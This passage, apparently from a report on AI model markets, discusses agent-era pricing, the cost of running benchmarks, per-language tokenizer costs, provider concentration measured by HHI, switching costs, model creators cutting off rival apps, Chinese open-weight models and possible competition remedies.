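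Both companies are also training their own models to replace some of the hosted ones. In November Figma gave customers more access without raising prices, and its own model's share of the work had doubled, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026). A firm with a few hundred subscribers can't easily train its own model, so it has to rely on caps and cheaper hosted models.

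Agents also make it harder to charge by the number of employees. One employee can now set off thousands of automated steps, so a company's headcount is a poor guide to what it costs to serve. On 3 December, Atlassian, which makes the project software Jira, began enforcing allowances and charging for AI credits, automated workflow steps and some customer requests that its agent resolves without a person (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*).

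### What experiments cost researchers

Universities and non-profits pay the same token prices but usually have no customers to pass them on to. The best cost records come from academic papers on testing agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of running one coding agent through five benchmarks with each of three models. One run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, cost between $715 and $935. All five benchmarks cost from about $2,700 to $5,700 per model. A team that reran SWE-bench Verified 30 times while improving its agent would spend more than $21,000.

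Shi and colleagues reduce the bill by stopping each run once its outcome is clear. Their software learns from other agents' past runs. On SWE-bench Verified, it saved 33 percent of input tokens and 29 percent of output tokens, and changed agents' measured success rates by 1.1 percentage points on average. The saving is useful, but most of the bill remains, and the method can't be used on a benchmark that no agents have attempted.

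Other projects have similar costs. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can do AI research, costs about $300 in API credit and $360 in chip time for a full run. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests systems that write research reports. Its 144 cases cost $1,611 to build, and running them costs between $30 and $307 for the systems whose costs it lists. But the team kept only those 144 of the 720 cases it first built. If each discarded case cost as much as each one kept, building all 720 cost about $8,000.

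Lower token prices haven't necessarily made testing models cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant while the price of a given level of ability fell. Running it with some models cost thousands of dollars. The paper warns that such costs are putting independent testing out of reach for academics. It adds that private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over some of this testing but share only part of their data.

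Free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic help some researchers, but $1,000 in credits would pay for only one pass through SWE-bench Verified with one model, not the repeated runs needed to tell a real improvement from luck.

Money also affects whether anyone can check a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of well-known papers on agent benchmarks, which found that the papers disclosed almost nothing about what their experiments cost. One system can cost nine times as much as another that performs almost equally well, so a reader who doesn't know the costs can't tell whether a better score came from a better method or from more spending. *AstaBench* (2025) calculates every system's cost from the same frozen price list so that results from different dates are comparable.

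A provider can retire a hosted model within a year of its release, and peer review can take that long, so the model may be unavailable by the time a paper is published, even to researchers who could pay for it. Researchers who need others to be able to repeat their work therefore have a reason to use open-weight models.

### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

A tokenizer learns from sample text which sequences of letters are common enough to get a token of their own. If the sample is mostly English, English words tend to stay whole and words in other languages break into pieces. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 splits it into nine.

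Petrov and co-authors found in 2023 that the same content could take 2 to 15 times as many tokens, depending on the language. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's API in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got poorer results.

Some newer tokenizers have much smaller gaps between languages. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 pieces of beginner programming advice from English into five languages and counted the tokens. The table shows each translation's token count as a multiple of the English count.

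| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Yoruba had the largest gap on GPT-4o even though it uses the Latin alphabet, perhaps because its accents and underdots are rare in the training text. The gap is probably larger in ordinary conversation than in these results, because the translations kept error names and code in English. For short Bengali phrases with little English in them, the ratio on GPT-4o was 2.11. Human reviewers checked the Bengali and Hindi translations, but the other three were machine translations that received only a quick inspection.

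The choice of model can affect token counts as much as the language does. In Ovcharov's tests, the same Greek text took 2.29 tokens per word on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 on Qwen3, so a Greek firm would pay for two and a half times as many input tokens with Qwen3. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, but counts per word exaggerate the extra cost for some languages. Finnish, for example, often uses one word where English uses several.

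A new tokenizer can also narrow the cost gap between languages by making English more expensive. Claude Sonnet 5's tokenizer sharply raised the token count for English but barely changed it for Mandarin, so Mandarin became cheaper relative to English without saving its speakers any money.

### What this means in poorer countries

The application in the earlier example spends $6 a month on an ordinary English-speaking user. At the GPT-4o ratios, the same use would cost $9.36 in Bengali and $14.22 in Yoruba, if the ratios also hold for the model's answers. A $20 subscription would lose its entire margin if 1.3 percent of Yoruba-speaking users were heavy users, compared with 7.2 percent of English-speaking users.

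Many speakers of these languages also have lower incomes. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.4 percent of a $5,000 monthly income and 10 percent of a $200 one. API prices aren't adjusted for income, so a builder in a poor country may have to charge less than an American competitor while paying for more tokens. Roy and colleagues measured tokens, not incomes or sales, so their results don't show how many people these prices exclude.

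They suggest that running models locally could help students with poor internet access and little money. This avoids the API bill, but inefficient tokenizers still make answers slower and leave less room for text. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a model that accepts 128,000 tokens would hold only as much Bengali as 82,000 tokens of English, and with Qwen2.5's, only about 28,000. But both open models in the study are old, and Llama 4 Maverick's results in European languages suggest that some newer open models waste far fewer tokens.

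### Has access widened or narrowed?

Access has widened for any fixed job because the price of a given level of ability has fallen so much. A student can afford to build something like SaaStr's valuation tool, and most small firms can afford the credit needed for high rate limits.

The argument that the best models have become harder to afford is stronger when based on the cost of a finished job. Per token, even Claude Fable 5.2 is cheaper than GPT-4 was at launch. But agents use so many tokens that one evaluation can cost a university group hundreds of dollars, and Canva, with quarterly revenue of more than $900 million, couldn't afford to give everyone its new tools in April. Canva brought its costs down within months, but a smaller company might not have had the engineers to do that or the money to wait.

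Whether this matters to a builder depends on how capable a model the work needs. Cheaper models already process most tokens, and most customers of a translation or support app would probably not notice if the app used one. A researcher studying the risks of the strongest models can't use a cheaper one instead, and neither can a start-up whose rivals win customers by using the best model available.

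Prices have fallen fastest for builders who need only a small model. In July 2026 Anthropic charged ten times as much for output from Fable 5 as from Haiku 4.5, its smallest model at the time. It now charges 80 times as much for Fable 5.2 as for Haiku 5.5, although both cost less than the models they replaced.

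## Concentration and dependence on a few providers

A market is concentrated when a few sellers make most of the sales. A customer is dependent when it can't leave its seller quickly or cheaply. Concentration and dependence can each exist without the other. If only two companies sold models but the models behaved identically, a customer could switch in an afternoon. A firm that had spent a year fitting its product to one model would find it hard to move even if fifty companies sold models.

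### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares in percent. With four sellers at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two largest merged, the HHI would rise to 5,400. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The HHI depends on how broadly one defines the market. Suppose translation and programming are equally large, and company A handles 90 percent of translation and 10 percent of programming, while company B handles the rest. Each task has an HHI of 8,200, but the two together have an HHI of 5,000.

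Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenRouter's token counts for 2025. Translation had an HHI of nearly 8,000, about what an 89–11 split between two companies would give. Programming, health and marketing were between 3,000 and 5,000, and the figure for all tasks together was much lower. Customers may still have a choice where the figure is high. Most models can translate, for example, so a translation firm that dislikes the leading model can try one used mainly by programmers.

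The leaders also changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model in the first week of December 2025, with 12 percent of all tokens. A year later, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* had no xAI model in the top ten.

DeepSeek now leads by a wide margin. Its two most popular models processed about 121 trillion of the platform's roughly 250 trillion tokens in the last week of November 2026, an estimate based on weekly changes in the ranking. That share of almost half alone adds about 2,360 points to the HHI.

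Du estimates that concentration in the whole market fell sharply, from an HHI of 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to hurry. But Du had no sales data and estimated the shares from proxies. Du also calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated" based on an older cut-off of 2,500, though it is still high under the 2023 guidelines.

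Spending by large companies has instead become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on APIs rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. These shares imply that the HHI rose from about 2,800 to 4,100. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

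| Sample | What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues: translation on OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens | Nearly 8,000 |
| Demirer and colleagues: programming, health and marketing on OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens | 3,000–5,000 |
| OpenRouter: all tasks, last week of November 2026 | Tokens | About 2,500 |
| Du: whole market, early 2023 to early 2026 | Estimates from proxies | 4,558, falling to 2,086 |
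| Menlo Ventures: enterprise API use, 2025 to 2026 | Spending | About 2,800, rising to 4,100 |

OpenRouter's records leave out everyone who buys directly from a model's developer or a cloud company, and its customers probably depend less on any one model than most firms do. Spending figures give little weight to cheap models and leave out firms that run open-weight models on their own machines.

Which provider leads depends on whether share is measured in tokens or dollars. Closed models take nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter but handled only 22 percent of its tokens in late November. DeepSeek received 31 percent of the year's spending on open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), which would be about 8 percent of all spending on the platform. A company with half the tokens but a twelfth of the revenue can't raise prices the way a company with half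 the revenue might.

### How readily customers switch

Using models from several sources, or multi-homing, makes it easier to leave any one of them. In Microsoft Azure's records up to June 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. The share using several had risen from about 25 to 50 percent in two years, but most of those firms put over 90 percent of their usage on one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as mostly experimentation.

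Azure's records could understate or overstate firms' dependence on one model creator. Nearly all the popular closed models on Azure came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two of them counted as multi-homing even though it depended on one creator. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and bought Claude from Anthropic counted as using one model. A firm may also use a single model because it prefers it, not because switching is hard. Many firms on Azure dropped older models within weeks of GPT-4o's launch, so switching to a newer model from the same creator can't have been very hard for them.

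Moving between open and closed models may be harder. Lisk estimated that when one product's price rises, about 15 times as much usage moves to a typical product of the same kind, open or closed, as to one of the other kind (95 percent interval: 10 to 49). The ratio barely changed when Lisk excluded weeks in which a company's line-up of models had changed. It more than tripled when Lisk assumed a different amount of AI usage outside OpenRouter, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

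Lisk's data end in February 2026, and usage has since shifted heavily towards open-weight models. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 percent in early December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026. Total usage grew so much that closed models also gained, from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion tokens a week. Much of the growth in open-weight models must therefore have been new work, mostly by agents, rather than work that customers had moved from Claude or GPT.

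Some customers did leave, though. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes two larger companies. Thomson Reuters built its own model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to review documents, a task for which it had previously used Claude. Harvey, a legal software company with OpenAI as an investor, trained a model on top of Kimi K3 after years of customising closed models. Both companies had the staff and data to build their own models. A small firm could more easily switch to an existing model, as Lindy did.

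### What makes switching costly

A firm that changes models has to rewrite its prompts, because instructions that work well with one model may work poorly with another. It then has to test the results. Testing is quick for a program that sorts emails, but for one that drafts contracts, a lawyer may have to read hundreds of outputs to find the new model's typical mistakes.

Switching providers takes more work if a firm relies on its current provider's web search, file storage or agent software, because it can't take these tools with it. Request formats are a smaller problem, because aggregators translate between them.

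Caching discourages switching providers mid-task. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and input makes up 99 percent of the tokens agents use. An agent that switches partway through a task must resend its whole history at full price. A program that looks for the cheapest provider should therefore usually choose once per session rather than once per request.

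Volume discounts can make it expensive to move even part of a firm's work to another provider. Suppose a firm's usage would cost $100,000 a month at list prices, and its provider takes 20 percent off the whole bill if the firm commits to at least $90,000 of usage a month. The firm pays $80,000. A rival then offers to do $30,000 of that work for $18,000, or 40 percent less. If the firm accepts, it loses the discount and pays full price for the remaining $70,000, so its total bill rises to $88,000. The rival would have to charge less than $10,000, two-thirds below the list price, for the firm to save money.

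Such discounts can have a legitimate purpose, since a large commitment helps a provider plan how many chips to rent. They can also keep out a rival that is cheaper and just as good at part of the work but can't yet do all of it. Outsiders can't tell how common these discounts are, because the contracts are private.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

Model creators increasingly sell finished products, so they compete with firms that buy their models, most clearly in coding. Menlo estimates that revenue from the creators' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while other companies' coding products grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. On these figures, the creators' share of the coding market rose from less than a quarter to about 70 percent, although Menlo presents the change as independent apps growing alongside the creators.

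A model developer can hurt a rival by refusing to supply it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding app, whose chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Both reasons are plausible, but the prospective owner seems to have mattered more than the shortage, since Windsurf soon regained full access to Claude after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf that July.

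In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. In January 2026 staff at xAI lost access to Claude in the coding editor Cursor. According to an internal message, this was because of a new Anthropic policy towards major competitors.

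These cases affected the customers very differently. OpenAI and xAI had their own models, but Windsurf's users wanted Claude, and a coding app that can't offer its users' favourite model may lose them to Anthropic's own app, Claude Code. Windsurf limited the damage by getting some Claude capacity from other hosts and letting customers use their own API keys.

A creator can also put pressure on a rival without cutting off its access. Willison estimated that his $100 monthly subscription gave him about $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. An independent coding app that paid those prices would lose about $900 a month on the same customer if it offered the same usage for $100. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans through outside agents such as OpenClaw, saying it had not designed the plans for that kind of use. Subscribers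 who preferred those agents then had to pay extra for that usage.

The example exaggerates the squeeze on a typical customer. Most subscribers use much less than Willison, large apps may get private discounts, and tokens priced at $1,000 cost the creator less than that to serve. To establish a squeeze, a regulator would have to determine whether the creator's own app would still make money if it paid the API price for the tokens its average subscriber uses. Only the creator has the records needed to do that.

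### Chinese and other open-weight models

CNBC reported in July that Chinese models' weekly share of the tokens American companies use on OpenRouter had peaked at 46 percent. Quartz (2026) and Human Progress, which reprinted part of the CNBC article, both make clear that the share had been above 30 percent since 8 February and had reached 46 percent once. The 46 percent figure is widely repeated, and The Decoder's summary applies it to all of OpenRouter's traffic instead of American companies' traffic.

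The figure was soon out of date. Later that month, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited a Bloomberg estimate of about 60 percent. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six Chinese models processed 111 of the 210 trillion tokens used by OpenRouter's customers worldwide in the week to 22 November, or 53 percent. Including less popular Chinese models would raise that share to perhaps two-thirds.

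These figures don't describe American companies in general. Menlo estimates that open-weight models from all countries account for 4 percent of spending and 19 percent of enterprise usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier. In Ramp's records, which Nolan cites, only 6.1 percent of businesses that paid for AI in July paid for a platform that serves open-weight models. Ramp's economist found that the growth of open models hadn't yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

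Open-weight models still give customers an alternative for routine work. American start-ups often buy Chinese models from hosts that keep customer data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

The low prices may also last. Nolan reports that DeepSeek had a gross margin of 82.9 percent on its API business in the first seven months of 2026, so its prices were well above the cost of serving each token. The company still lost money overall, and will need investors or higher revenue to keep training new models.

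Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so open alternatives for the hardest work arrive later. A firm that summarises documents can wait, but a coding company may lose customers in that time if its competitors already have the better model.

The use of open-weight models is also concentrated. Seven Chinese developers account for 83 percent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, and DeepSeek alone for 46 percent. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, customers could keep using its existing models but would need another developer for newer ones. Publishing weights also does not guarantee that hosts will compete to offer a model. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 137 open models with only one host on OpenRouter and 14 with at least ten.

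A model's creator can also keep some control through its licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and by August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of the revenue from hosting the model. At 30 percent, a host that charged $15 per million output tokens would pay Moonshot $4.50 and have $10.50 left to cover its own costs. If the large clouds accept such terms, they will have less room to cut prices.

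### Aggregators and several clouds

Aggregators reduce dependence by letting a customer change models with a small edit to its software. Rankings from the aggregator OpenRouter show that Tencent's Hy4 Flash lost 65 percent of its traffic there, about 16 trillion tokens, in the week to 7 December. A promotion may have ended or a few very large users may have left, but a loss that large in one week is possible only if customers can leave easily.

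A customer who uses an aggregator still has to test each new model, and also depends on the aggregator. If OpenRouter goes offline, a firm that has no other account loses access to hundreds of models at once. A large firm can reduce this risk by keeping direct accounts with the two or three model creators it uses most.

Buying the same closed model from several clouds protects a firm against a fault at one of them and may let it use a cloud contract it already has. It seldom lowers the price, because nearly all hosts charge the same for a closed model. It also doesn't help when the creator has to withdraw a model, as happened on every cloud in June 2026.

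### What competition authorities have done

Authorities first looked at partnerships between model developers and cloud companies. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change clouds and could give cloud companies sensitive information about them. The report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, the judge in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly banned exclusive distribution deals for search and the Gemini app. The ban protects rival chat apps but has little effect on firms that buy models through an API.

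Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and decided it couldn't treat them as mergers. In July 2025, after an inquiry into cloud computing, it found that less than 1 percent of customers changed cloud providers each year, and recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. In October it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose such rules on the company. The decision covered AI-written search results but not the Gemini assistant.

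The European Union has the most direct rules on switching providers. Under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud provider can require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer and must normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the move. The Act probably covers many hosted models, since customers use them as cloud services. In November 2025, the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on very large platforms.

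The Commission's case against Meta is closer to the Windsurf dispute. Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface, which shut out rival AI assistants but not its own. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order a temporary reversal. If the Commission can require a messaging service to admit competing assistants, a coding app might argue that a model creator should have to supply apps that compete with its own. That argument would be harder to win, because WhatsApp dominates messaging in much of Europe and no model creator is as dominant in its market.

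### Comparing remedies

Some remedies need a law, while others are available to any customer that plans ahead.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback models | Outages and sudden withdrawal | Weaker results if the replacement is worse |
| Notice periods | Time to test and move | Loss of the model in the end |
| Portability rules | Moving data and settings | Differences in how models behave |
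| Non-discrimination duties | Cut-offs and margin squeezes | Shortages that affect every customer |
| Public computing | Dependence on private hosts | Access to closed models |

A fallback model from a second provider is the cheapest way to protect against losing access to the first. If each provider is unavailable 1 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year instead of 88 hours. But two models on the same cloud can fail together, and a firm can lose two American models at once if the government restricts both. An open-weight model at a separate host is a safer backup. The firm also has to test the backup regularly and keep a high enough rate limit there, or it may fail when it is needed.

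A notice period would have helped Windsurf. If a firm needs six weeks to test a replacement and gets five days' warning, it has to spend more than five weeks without the model or with an untested one. The EU's two-month limit doesn't solve this, because it caps the notice a departing customer must give and sets no minimum for providers. A rule requiring providers to give 90 days' notice would need an exception for urgent security problems, and someone to check that providers didn't abuse it.

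Portability rules work well for files, settings and logs, but nobody can transfer a model's behaviour to another company's model. The nearest substitute would be to let customers train an open model on the answers they have already paid for, which creators' bans on distillation often prohibit. A narrow right to train a replacement for the customer's own use would make switching providers much easier. Creators would object that distillers could pose as ordinary customers, which is a reasonable worry given the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported.

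Non-discrimination duties deal most directly with creators that compete with their customers. A creator would have to offer rival apps the same models, prices and notice as other customers of similar size, and perhaps as its own products. Deciding which differences are fair is hard. Anthropic has good reason to vet customers for Mythos and to ration a model when chips are scarce, but it could use either reason to disadvantage a rival. A strict duty might also lead a creator to keep its best model for its own apps, which would leave independent developers worse off. A law could prevent that only by forcing creators to sell, and governments have usually reserved such duties for companies that customers can't avoid, such as telephone networks.

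Public computing could host open-weight models for universities, charities and small firms, or train new ones. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. This would do little for a start-up that needs the strongest coding model now. Most public clusters would also still have to buy their chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.
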